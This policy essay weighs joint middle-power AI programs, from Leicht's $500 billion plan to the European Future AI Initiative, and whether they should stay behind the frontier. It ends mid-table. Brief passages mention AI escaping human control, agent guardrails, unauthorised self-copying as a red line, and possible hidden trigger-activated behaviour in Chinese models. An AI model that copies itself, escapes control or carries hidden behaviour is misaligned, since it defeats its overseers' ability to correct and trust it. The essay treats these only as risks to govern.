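The budget also leaves little room for restraint. Besides computing hardware, Leicht allows about $65 billion for staff, $25 billion to buy existing AI companies, $25 billion to take over or rent computing power until the new sites are ready, and $80 billion for subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support. With energy and access to foreign coding agents, the items add up to roughly the full $500 billion. The budget has no separate sum for safety research or testing. Some of that work would presumably be funded under staff and computing power, where it would compete for money with the effort to catch up.

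In Leicht's proposal, the closest thing to a mechanism for slowing development is an official called a project czar. Each member government would appoint one, at about the rank of a minister, with a team of experts. The czars would warn the project when it ran into policies that governments would not compromise on, and warn governments when their actions came too close to slowing the project down. A czar could therefore warn about a dangerous training run, but Leicht treats czars as liaisons and deliberately separates them from the technical work so that bureaucracy does not delay it.

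A publicly funded project might still behave better than a company in some respects. Leicht points out that it would not need to attract consumers at first, so it could avoid addictive products and much of the harm to children that has made American developers unpopular. But Leicht thinks a project that fails to reach the frontier is not worth pursuing as a response to dependence, so deliberately stopping short would defeat its purpose.

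### Adapting other developers' models

Under a proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, middle powers would avoid most of this expense by distilling stronger models and adapting open-weight ones instead of competing to train the best model from scratch. A joint program might, for instance, take a Chinese open-weight model, train it further on European law and medicine, and run it on public hardware.

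A program that adapts open-weight models would normally be behind the frontier without anyone enforcing a lag. If the best open-weight model trailed the public frontier by three months, and the program took another three to adapt and test it, members would get a system about six months behind. The members' system would improve as open models improved.

The approach also makes a promise of restraint easier to believe. A program that only adapts models does not need a huge cluster, and its staff get little practice at the largest training runs. To compete at the frontier, its members would first have to buy the chips and hire the people, so their breakout time would be long and outsiders could see much of the preparation. A program that trained its own large models every year would already have the chips and staff.

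It would be less reliable as a limit on dangerous abilities. Training an open model on a large private collection of laboratory data could conceivably make it among the best in the world in some area of biology, so the founders would still have to test the model separately in each dangerous field.

The other weakness is that the program would depend on models that outside developers could withhold. Leicht notes that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and other companies could do the same. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that developers will keep releasing the most capable open models. If members lost access to such models, they would face a stricter limit than they had chosen, and could relax it only by starting the expensive program they had hoped to avoid.

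### Safety-only and research-only programs

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the *Blueprint* but has also argued for programs with narrower aims. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries that would work out how to build safe AI and how to defend people against AI systems that had escaped human control. Spreading the work across several laboratories and governments would make it harder for any one of them to misuse the results.

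In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build what it calls Scientist AI. A Scientist AI would try to understand the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, whereas companies increasingly train models to act as agents. It could be used as a guardrail for those agents. If an agent proposed deleting a set of files, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this causes serious harm, and software would block the deletion if the probability were too high.

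This limits the kind of system a program may build, but not how much the system may know. A program could become extremely useful to scientists and doctors without ever building an agent. But as with any ban on agents, a user could turn the system into an agent by adding a scaffold. To prevent this, the program would have to control who used the model and how, which is hard to do if it publishes the model.

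The two approaches Bengio supports could overlap, because a safer design that also turned out to be more capable would serve both aims. Abecassis and colleagues suspect that further progress, for example in reasoning, may need advances beyond current methods, and they think a multinational program could focus on finding them. Leicht thinks LawZero is unlikely to succeed, because a leading company with far more chips would probably discover any better method first.

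A program that does only basic research is closest to the original CERN, and the EU is already setting one up. Its RAISE initiative (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is meant to connect existing institutes. A call for proposals on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a joint program that would function as a distributed "European AI Institute". The participating institutes would jointly supervise doctoral students, support postdoctoral researchers, and "further develop basic science in AI". In November 2026, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence won the Commission's competition to pilot a virtual institute under RAISE, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). It brings together institutions from 17 countries.

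The stated research aims include no capability limit, which is unsurprising because a network of professors and doctoral students is not going to train a rival to GPT-6.2 Astra. But basic research can advance the frontier without producing a frontier model. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 Google paper mainly about machine translation, introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. The paper's own models were small by current standards, and other developers later used the design to build much larger ones. If a research-only program published a discovery that important, the leading developers would probably be the first to exploit it, because they have the most chips. Founders who worry about speeding up the race would have to limit what the program publishes, because a capability limit on its own systems would not help.

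### Proposals with limits on everyone

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more radical approach in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. They proposed that a single international institution be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, while narrow AI tools could continue. The consortium would have strong security and focus on safety, and its members would share the benefits.

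MAGIC is almost the reverse of a follower-only mandate. The consortium would be at the frontier because nobody else could work there. The absence of rivals would slow it down. If no other laboratory were six months behind, the consortium could spend an extra year on testing and lose nothing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is stricter because it would ban the largest training runs for everyone, including an international project.

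Middle powers such as Canada and France cannot impose a moratorium on the United States and China. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set political feasibility aside and describe their paper as a vision of one possible future. If middle powers founded the consortium alone, its exclusive rights would apply only in their own countries, and it would be another developer trying to catch up.

Still, one part of MAGIC would be useful to a middle-power program. A limit in a joint charter binds only the joint program. If France signed up to a twelve-month lag but helped Mistral get closer to the frontier than that, or Japan did the same through a separate national project, the commitment would achieve very little. MAGIC's members would agree to stop such projects on their own territory. A smaller coalition could copy that rule, but governments with a national champion would strongly oppose it, and Abecassis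 and colleagues expect members' companies to build on the joint models.

In a 2025 paper, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposed four institutions for governing frontier AI, separating those that regulate it from the one that builds it. National regulators would assess large training runs and could require approval in advance. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check the regulators. States without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the frontier training runs.

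This arrangement makes it much clearer who could stop a training run. The regulator could refuse permission, and it would be separate from the body building the model. An ordinary joint program could adopt that separation without the rest of the arrangement. Its members might give a national AI safety institute, or several jointly, the right to block any run above a certain size.

For middle powers, the drawback of Belfield's partnership is that the United States would lead it. As members, allies would have more say than they did when the American government switched off Fable 5. But if Leicht is right that officials gave allies no serious thought in June, it is hard to be confident that a future administration would respect an inconvenient vote by its junior partners. Belfield's design is best suited to a United States that wants partners and accepts limits on itself.

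### Would a joint program distract from red lines?

Some critics object that a CERN for AI would distract governments from agreeing on red lines, meaning things that no AI developer or user may do, such as letting a system copy itself without permission. Negotiations over where to put the laboratory and who runs it could use up much of the limited time and patience that diplomats and ministers have. The program could also change what its members want, because a government that has spent billions on a model has a new reason to oppose any rule that would stop it.

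Abecassis and colleagues argue that states with their own advanced AI have more influence in negotiations and can keep the United States or China from setting the rules alone. On this view, a coalition that depends entirely on American models would struggle to restrict what American companies build.

Several of the people involved evidently think governments can do both. In September 2025 the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The *Blueprint* appeared two months later. Its lead drafter was a CeSIA researcher, and Bengio, who had signed the call, was a co-author.

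The reply is only partly convincing. A capable program would give its members more influence in negotiations, but they might use it to seek market access or military advantages rather than red lines. Founders could most simply show that they still cared about red lines by putting some in the program's charter, which would not require agreement from Washington or Beijing. They would then have a working example to bring to the negotiations. The frontier proposals do not include this option, although it would cost far less than anything else they recommend.

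### The European Future AI Initiative

The most important test of these ideas is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched at a technology summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing power and private investment to create an open, non-profit research laboratory.

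Reports disagree on what the laboratory is for. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory that will work on frontier AI models, reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. The French presidency's communiqué instead sets out the mission under a heading that begins "Beyond Large Language Models". The laboratory is to take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities can provide. Its results should lead to new European companies.

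The disagreement probably goes back to earlier versions of the plan. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) endorsed it when it was called the European Frontier AI Initiative. CFG said that France, Germany and the Commission would launch it in the first quarter of 2026, and hoped for more powerful and more reliable models. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The early research priorities were reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for good results), agents, "physical AI" (which includes robots) and world models (which learn to predict how their surroundings will change).

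By December, officials had changed "Frontier" in the name to "Future". This is weak evidence by itself, since names change for many reasons, but it is consistent with the communiqué. The best reading is that EFAI will look for new kinds of AI and has no instruction to match the best language models, though its founders would surely welcome a new approach that overtook them. Agents and reinforcement learning are also central to the leading companies' work, so research "beyond" language models may still be close to the frontier in subject matter.

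The funding supports the same conclusion. The first stage will provide more than €1 billion, and private partners have committed an initial €800 million over five years. The Élysée names two of these partners, Schwarz Digits, part of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chip company AMD. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single computing cluster, so the private partners' initial five-year commitment would cover less than a month of that rent.

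The participating countries also plan to give the laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip most developers use to train AI. This is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, or a little under half of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. Leicht's project would have about three million chips of a newer type.

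At the speed assumed earlier for Jupiter's chips, that yearly allowance would give EFAI about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and less than a third of its estimate for Grok 4, both from 2025. However, the communiqué gives the allowance in hours without specifying the chip, and some of Europe's public machines are old. An Nvidia A100, the chip in Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, does about a third as much work per hour as Jupiter's chips. With either chip, a training run that used the full allowance would leave the laboratory no computing time for other experiments that year, which is unrealistic.

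EFAI would therefore start far behind the leaders in scale, whatever its founders promised. A rule that it must stay twelve months behind the public frontier would probably have no effect for years. But if the founders had adopted a compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, they would have had to plan around it from the first large experiment. The laboratory could pass that figure in about 25 days with the faster chips, or about 80 with the older ones, by using its whole compute allowance on one run.

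They do not appear to have adopted such a rule. Élysée describes the laboratory's mission and resources but no required lag, capability ceiling or compute cap. It promises that the work will follow "open science", which could mean publishing papers, computer code, trained weights or all of these. A paper on a new method would let competitors repeat the work, while published weights would give everyone a finished system. Juijn and colleagues earlier advised being open only where that is responsible, which at least allows that some results might have to stay secret.

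The AI Act would fill part of the gap. As a last resort, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market. But the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A research laboratory could probably train a very capable system without taking on duties under the Act, as long as it did not release the system. The Commission, which would enforce the Act, is also one of the initiative's backers.

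A follower-only mandate would probably suit EFAI badly, because the laboratory's purpose is to discover something that nobody else has. Such research also tends to progress in jumps. A new design might perform far worse than the best language models for three years, easily satisfying a twelve-month lag, and then overtake them in a few months once the researchers got it to work. The mandate would then require the laboratory to wait for competitors using a completely different method. A ceiling on specific dangerous abilities would probably work better, since the laboratory could apply it to any design. The tests would have to work for systems that are not language models, and most current tests require a system that can read instructions and write an answer.

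Spin-out companies create another gap. The communiqué makes new startups an explicit aim, and Bertuzzi's report also mentions spin-outs. Suppose the laboratory tested a promising new design at a small scale and stopped at its limit. Its researchers could leave, raise private money and train a version a hundred times larger. The limit would be little use unless the laboratory's licences applied it to every company that used its work. Investors would dislike such licences, and so would governments that joined to create European companies.

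EFAI's founders could still write a capability limit into its statutes. They intend to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several member states run a project together. The Élysée says the Commission will speed up the approval process, which implies that the consortium does not exist yet. Its members will have to agree on statutes that state its tasks and rules, and a capability limit would require little sacrifice at that stage, when the laboratory has no model to give up.

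The day after the launch, at the close of the gathering in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and added, "we can win this race". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes the remark in a report on a separate pledge by eight large companies, so it is not a statement of EFAI's mandate. But it suggests that Macron is unlikely to propose that the new laboratory commit to staying behind the frontier.

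Leicht had criticised the initiative in June for the opposite reason, calling it one of several good ideas that the Commission had watered down until they were no longer ambitious. Both complaints can be fair, because EFAI has too little money to replace Fable 5 for its members if they were cut off, and it has made no visible promise that would reassure anyone if one of its long-shot projects succeeded.

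| Proposal or program | Position relative to the frontier | Limit on its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Reach it, then track or surpass it | None |
| Juijn and colleagues | Build Europe's own frontier models | None among the nine recommended features |
| Leicht | Reach it within about two years | None |
| Lawfare proposal | Behind, using other developers' models | Depends on what others release or sell |
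| Bengio's Scientist AI | A different kind of system | No agents, but any level of knowledge |
| RAISE institute | Basic research only | None in the stated research aims |
| MAGIC | Alone at the frontier | None fixed; a moratorium binds everyone else |
| Belfield's partnership | At the frontier, under US leadership | Regulators could refuse a training run |
| European Future AI Initiative | New kinds of AI, far behind in scale | None in the stated mission |

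## Is a program behind the frontier still worth paying for?

Unless its members are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, a joint program will be behind the frontier whether or not its charter requires it. The founders therefore have to ask what such a program would be useful for before they decide whether to require it to stay behind. Leicht, who worked out what a frontier program would cost, thinks one behind the frontier would be of very little use.

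### Useless or unnecessary?

Leicht argues that a joint program that trails the frontier would waste money in either of two futures. In one, the best AI systems have become vital to the economy and to national security, and the US government controls them tightly and shares them with few outsiders. A follower then can't study or distill the leading systems, and having the second-best systems doesn't make up for its rivals having the best. In the other future, anyone can buy access, so a country can import the best systems and spend what it would have spent on training its own on making better use of AI.

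Leicht accepts that followers have some uses. They slightly weaken the bargaining position of American companies, for example, and they let a government train a model on data it would not want to share. But Leicht thinks these benefits justify only encouraging private followers through ordinary economic policy.

The argument makes four assumptions that are open to question: that a follower must be able to see the frontier, that second place has little value during a lockdown, that importing is good enough when access is open, and that governments will face either a lockdown or open access, with nothing in between.

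Followers distill the leaders' public models and use them to find out what has become possible, which spares them some dead ends. They also read published research and hire people who have worked at the leading companies. A lockdown would end distillation of the best systems and hide what those systems can do, but it would not immediately stop the movement of papers and people. Leicht's own $500 billion project relies on hiring former employees of the leading companies, who would make up most of its technical staff and bring their methods with them. Leicht expects followers to learn less this way as companies become more secretive and AI agents do more of the work. A lockdown would therefore probably make following slower and more expensive, and the damage would grow each year.

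The value of a model behind the frontier depends on whether its user is competing with someone. A ministry defending its network against an attacker with a better model could be in serious trouble. But a tax office that uses AI to sort letters has no competitor, so last year's model is still good enough. With a twelve-month lag, the program's system could have a time horizon of about 2.7 hours today, which is enough for a great deal of office work.

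*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes a similar distinction. It argues that countries need the frontier only where small differences in ability create vulnerabilities or advantages that build up over time, as in national security and some markets. For these areas, it recommends national models that stay behind the American frontier and provide an "always-on fallback", but a weaker model helps least there, and the argument works better for all the other areas.

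Leicht is right that importing is cheaper while access is open. But an importer still depends on the supplier and its government. A country can avoid much of that dependence by running an open-weight model at home, so dependence alone doesn't justify training a new model.

### Between lockdown and free access

The assumption that access will be either closed or open is the weakest of the four. *Against Comparative Advantage* describes access as a spectrum. AI companies already give customers different response times and usage limits. They also vet customers for some systems, such as OpenAI's life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. According to reports the essay cites, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government on a trip to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos.

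Under an arrangement like this, a bank in Tokyo might have the best model while a hospital in Warsaw had one from last year. A follower could still learn from the hospital's model, and the hospital would have a reason to want an alternative in case its terms of access got worse. Leicht's argument barely covers the hospital's situation.

Governments could also try to improve their access without training anything. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, using frontier AI so widely that companies would lose a lot by withdrawing it, and buying shares in those companies once they go public. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says that aligning with an AI superpower offers speed and stability, but warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. A company can also honour a guarantee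 only if its government lets it. In June 2026, a contract with Anthropic would not have preserved a foreign ministry's access, because Anthropic was obeying an order from its government.

### Insurance against losing access

Leicht compares a follower with the best choice in each future, but members have to pay before they know which future they will get. Any program needs time to hire staff and obtain chips, so members could not start one in the week they lost access.

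Suppose a program costs €5 billion a year, and its members think the chance of a serious, lasting cutoff is 10% a year. The program pays for itself as insurance if it would save them at least roughly €50 billion in a cutoff. That is about 0.3% of the EU's annual output, which is not an absurd amount to expect from keeping AI running in hospitals, banks and ministries.

The saving, however, depends on what members would use without the program, and they would use an open-weight model. This is the biggest problem for a follower-only mandate, because the best open-weight models trail the public frontier by about three to six months on most estimates. A program required to stay twelve months behind would therefore produce a worse model than one anybody can download. In a cutoff, its members would sensibly switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, or to Amazon's Ergo if they did not trust a Chinese model.

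The program becomes useful if open releases stop too. Suppose the last good open-weight model comes out three months behind the frontier. It then falls another month behind every month, while the program stays twelve months behind. The program's model catches up with the open one after nine months. After two years the open model is 27 months behind, and if the frontier's time horizon still doubles every 3.6 months, the program's model has a time horizon about eighteen times as long as the open model's.

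So a program that stays twelve months behind the frontier is bad insurance against a short cutoff but could be good insurance against a long one, provided it can keep up without seeing the frontier. Members could cover the first nine months much more cheaply by storing the best open-weight models and keeping enough chips to run them. They should probably do that whether or not they set up a program. With a six-month mandate, the stored models would be better than the program's own for only three months instead of nine, but the program would cost more and give its rivals more reason to worry.

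### Four objections from the *Blueprint*

Abecassis and colleagues, who want a program that reaches the frontier, give four objections to adopting open models or fast-following. They treat the two options together, but it makes a large difference whether a program uses other developers' models or trains its own.

Licences can restrict what a borrower does with a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, and other developers limit commercial use. Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not depend on systems whose legal availability is uncertain. A program that trains a model from scratch owns it and so avoids this uncertainty. A borrower can reduce it by choosing models with looser licences, but may then have to pass over the best model.

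Open releases may also stop if security agencies restrict dangerous models, as governments once controlled exports of cryptography. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds a commercial reason, which is that a company that gives away a model costing billions struggles to recoup the money. It notes that the two latest models in Alibaba's Qwen series were closed, and that Meta kept Muse Spark closed partly because it triggered internal safety thresholds. However, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November after reducing its hacking ability, so danger does not always prevent a release. If open releases did stop, a borrower would be stuck with ageing models. A program that trains its own models would lose a source for distillation, but its members would value its models more.

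The economic objection is that AI may be a winner-take-most market. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the biggest supplier can charge less than a smaller one and still make more money. Abecassis and colleagues cite the $500 billion Stargate project and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic as signs that investors expect lasting advantages, but investors have been wrong about technology before. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) argues that the market's structure is still unsettled. In one of the essay's four scenarios, costs fall and AI models become like generic medicines. In another, models become as interchangeable as crude oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them.

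A winner-take-most market would ruin a follower that needed paying customers. It matters less to a program that governments mainly use themselves, as long as they keep funding it. An army can similarly keep a field hospital that would lose money on the open market.

The objection about mounting costs applies most strongly to a program that trains its own models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the leaders will earn money from AI and reinvest it, whereas followers will need continuous subsidies. They also expect weaker models to make the whole domestic economy less efficient. Members can largely avoid this inefficiency by letting companies buy whatever models they like. Leicht suggests that governments might have to push companies towards the project's models to create a market, and warns that this would be a disaster if the models were inferior. A program that intends to stay behind should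 therefore not count on private demand. Doing without it makes the program less harmful but also removes the most obvious way to reduce the subsidy.

### Carnegie's four worlds

Leicht and the *Blueprint* disagree about what to build, but both expect the best systems to be much better than the alternatives. In the Carnegie Endowment's October 2026 article, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil treat this as an open question. They sort possible futures into four worlds, according to whether frontier progress is fast or slow and whether the frontier premium is high or low.

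In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, the leading companies learn to prevent distillation, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. The United States restricts its best systems, and a middle power's best option may be to control part of the supply chain that the Americans need.

The other three worlds are called Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their positions in the table are based on what their names suggest. The last column is an inference from the grid, not Carnegie's view, and assumes a twelve-month follower-only mandate.

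| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Is a self-limited program worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Partly, as a fallback for routine work |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Yes, more than in any other world |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rarely, since free models are better |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Rarely, since free models are good enough |

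Tiered Access suits a follower because the frontier moves slowly, so a fixed lag leaves a smaller capability gap. If time horizons doubled only once a year, a program twelve months behind would have half the frontier's horizon instead of a tenth. A ceiling would also stay useful for longer. The premium is large in this world, so members could not get something equally good for free.

In Chokepoint World, members would badly want an independent system, but the program's would be much weaker than the best American ones. It could keep public services running, though it would do little for an army. The US government could also block chip sales to the program. A limit tied to the public frontier might stall the program too. The founders could write in an exception for that case, but letting the program speed up in a crisis would also make its promise easier to escape.

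When the premium is small, a program that trains its own models has little to offer. Its members would do better to adapt open-weight models and help hospitals, factories and ministries use them. Even a generous budget would not change that, because the mandate would keep the program's models behind the free ones.

The world at the end of 2026 looks closest to Transform or Die. Progress is fast, and the think tank ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price of American ones. But even a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. At METR's doubling rate, an open model three months behind has a little over half the frontier's time horizon. Events in June 2026 also showed how quickly Washington could push the world towards Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that the world may move between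 the four boxes, which is a reason for members to keep some ability to train models even while free ones are better.

### The smart second mover

*The smart second mover*, an essay by Saa-Requejo and a co-author in the newsletter Silicon Continent, argues that Europe should stop trying to build general-purpose models and become very quick at using them. Despite its title, then, it is not an argument for a follower program. The essay compares Europe today with the United States and Germany in the nineteenth century, which applied British inventions on a larger scale. It predicts that AI will become a commodity, so most of the profit will go to the companies that fit it into factories, laboratories and offices.

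Saa-Requejo's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* defends that expectation by citing falling prices, frequent changes in which company has the best model, and open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. It proposes using public procurement to create European companies that turn general models into products for hospitals, schools and armies. A footnote concedes that everything changes if one company achieves artificial general intelligence. So the strategy works in the two worlds with a small premium but could fail badly in Chokepoint World.

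Competition economist Cristina Caffarra doubts that Europe would keep the profits even without such a breakthrough. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks a later proposal by Leicht to combine American models with European industrial data. She argues that once the factory and the model are integrated, whoever controls the technology will capture the value, and she wants Europe to build its own. This worry is reasonable for closed American services but applies much less to open-weight models, because the factory can keep its copy and the developer cannot change the terms for that version.

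Saa-Requejo proposes that public bodies buy only software that lets them replace the underlying model, ideally within a day. This would help whichever strategy governments choose. A fallback model would be no use in a cutoff if a hospital needed eighteen months to rebuild its systems around it. Governments can adopt this purchasing rule now, without a joint program.

### What the program adds to a free model

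The most obvious benefit of owning a model is assured supply, though no foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that has already been downloaded. The program would add a steady supply of new versions, as well as trust. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that Chinese models could contain hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and that researchers cannot yet reliably detect it. A defence ministry may therefore rule out Chinese models. Its free alternative would then be an American model such as Ergo, which was about six months behind the frontier in early December. A program twelve months behind would still have a worse model, but its advantage with these customers is that they would know who trained the model and on what.

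Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that a joint effort focus on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. This is a sensible way to keep the program small. But the program would also need chips to run its model, and demand would jump if every ministry switched to it as a fallback on the same day. The program could pause its research and use its training chips to serve the ministries. Its founders should agree on this in advance so that researchers don't first learn of it during a crisis.

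Users can also inspect and adapt a free model to a large extent, because anyone can study its weights or train it further on private data. Developers usually publish much less about how they made the model, including the training data. A program that trained its own model could show regulators how the model was made and trace a strange answer back to the documents that might have caused it. The program could also include medical records or court files from the start of training, under whatever privacy rules its members set. Training a free model further may work nearly as well for most purposes, so members should test that before they pay to train their own.

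Control over training matters most for safety research. Moonshot could compare versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without material on cyberattacks because it ran the training. An outsider with only the finished weights could not have done that experiment. A joint program could run many such comparisons and publish all the results, including the embarrassing ones. It could also give university researchers far more computing power than they can usually afford.

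The limit would restrict this research, though perhaps not very much. A program twelve months behind could not study problems that appear only in the newest systems, and outside researchers would already have more capable open-weight models to examine. But many useful experiments compare two versions of the same model, and for those, researchers need control over training more than they need the best model. Free models do not give them that control, but a follower does, in all four of Carnegie's worlds.

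The program's effect on bargaining is harder to judge. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a national model gives a country a better alternative to American models, so American companies cannot charge as much for access. Better alternatives do usually strengthen a buyer's position, but a national model helps only if it is better than the other alternatives available. While Kimi, an open Chinese model, is better than the program's model, the program gives a Japanese negotiator little extra leverage unless the customer refuses to use Chinese systems. It would give more if open releases stopped.

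The essay's main historical example is POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, and the US Export-Import Bank refused the company a loan. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. This history is a good reason not to assume that today's weaknesses are permanent. But POSCO became valuable by overtaking the leaders, which a follower-only program commits not to do. Members that want POSCO's result have a reason to drop that commitment as soon as they can.

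### Can a follower keep up when AI does the research?

All these benefits assume the program can stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier. This may become harder if the leaders use their best systems to build better ones. Leicht argues that a permanent follower will never have coding agents of its own that are good enough to match the leaders' accelerating gains.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing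 the code for running finished models. A public program would need a lot of that code to serve its members during a cutoff.

These figures show how much of the work agents can do but don't directly show how much faster OpenAI's models improve. A researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or decide which experiment to run next. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

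METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is more direct evidence. Mowshowitz reports that METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. There is a lot of uncertainty, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an outside assessment such as METR's. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could also be doing a great deal of useful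 work just to keep progress steady.

Suppose a program is twelve months behind when the leaders double their speed, and the program keeps its old pace. After one year, the program reaches the level the leaders had a year earlier, so its lag is still twelve months. But the leaders have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate while the program has made one, so the gap in ability has doubled from one year of old-rate progress to two. After another year, the lag is eighteen months and the gap is three years of old-rate progress. Members whose charter measures distance only in months would get no warning in the first year.

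The result is better if the program gets the same speed-up as the leaders twelve months later. Its lag then stays at twelve months, and the gap in ability doubles once and stops growing, as long as the leaders do not accelerate again. Leicht's "never" is therefore too strong, because a follower could keep a steady lag if its staff, chips and year-old agents gave it the same boost the leaders had a year before. But if the leaders kept accelerating, the follower's systems could become less and less useful by comparison even while the lag held steady.

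Existing followers have not fallen far behind so far. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models has risen only from three months to four, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of the lag in hacking have shrunk. This is encouraging for a joint program but not conclusive, because the best open-weight developers can learn from public American models, which a lockdown would prevent. They also have experience that a new program would need years to acquire.

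Agents are expensive too. OpenAI found that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for some. At the median rate, the 3,000 technical staff in Leicht's plan would use about $1.8 billion of AI in a year of 250 working days. Over eighteen months that comes to $2.7 billion, close to the $3 billion Leicht allows for foreign agents in the first eighteen months. A program with 500 researchers would need $300 million a year, a large bill for something like the European Future AI Initiative, whose first stage provides a little over €1 billion in total. OpenAI can run its own models at cost, whereas a follower has to pay the list price or use weaker agents.

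## Would holding back slow the race, and what could it earn in return?

Committing to stay behind the frontier makes a joint program less useful to its members, so founders who accept this limit presumably want something in return. They might hope that the leading developers will feel less pressure to race, or that the United States will offer technology in exchange. Both depend on the program being close enough to the frontier for the leaders to care what it does.

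### How a follower can speed up the leaders

A program can affect the race without building the best system, most directly by publishing discoveries that the leaders then use. Neither a follower-only mandate nor a capability ceiling would prevent this. A compute cap could even make such discoveries more likely, because researchers who aren't allowed to use more compute have a strong incentive to use it more efficiently.

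The program can also narrow the leaders' lead. A company two years ahead can spend six months on extra tests and still release first, but a company three months ahead cannot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek had now joined them. He wrote at the time that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". A leader whose lead is shrinking may therefore try to hold back its pursuer as well as hurry. That would hurt a program that buys American chips, although Amodei was worried about an authoritarian rival, not an ally.

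A follower-only mandate removes most of this pressure if the leaders believe it, because the program is not allowed to overtake a leader that stops to run tests. A ceiling has the same effect only once the frontier is well above it.

The effect of the program's demand for chips and staff is harder to predict. While the supply of chips is fixed, every chip the program buys is one an American company can't have, which slows the leaders slightly. Over several years, the program's orders could help chipmakers expand production, and the leaders would buy much of the extra output. Hiring researchers from the leading companies would slow those companies too, until some of the researchers went back with what they had learned. The size of the effect on the leaders matters more than its direction. The European Future AI Initiative's allowance, equivalent to about 11,400 chips, is too small for the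 leaders to notice, whereas Leicht's three million would be a large share of the market. Neither rule limits how many chips or people a program may have, though a program with modest aims will probably want fewer.

Finally, a program can worry the leaders just by being ready to catch up. If it has a large cluster and experienced staff, a cautious leader will plan for the possibility that the program's members drop the limit. The shorter the program's breakout time, the more seriously the leader will take that possibility. A follower-only mandate keeps the program about the same distance behind, so the threat lasts indefinitely. Under a ceiling, the threat fades as the distance grows.

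| Effect on the leaders | Follower-only mandate | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing useful methods | Remains | Remains |
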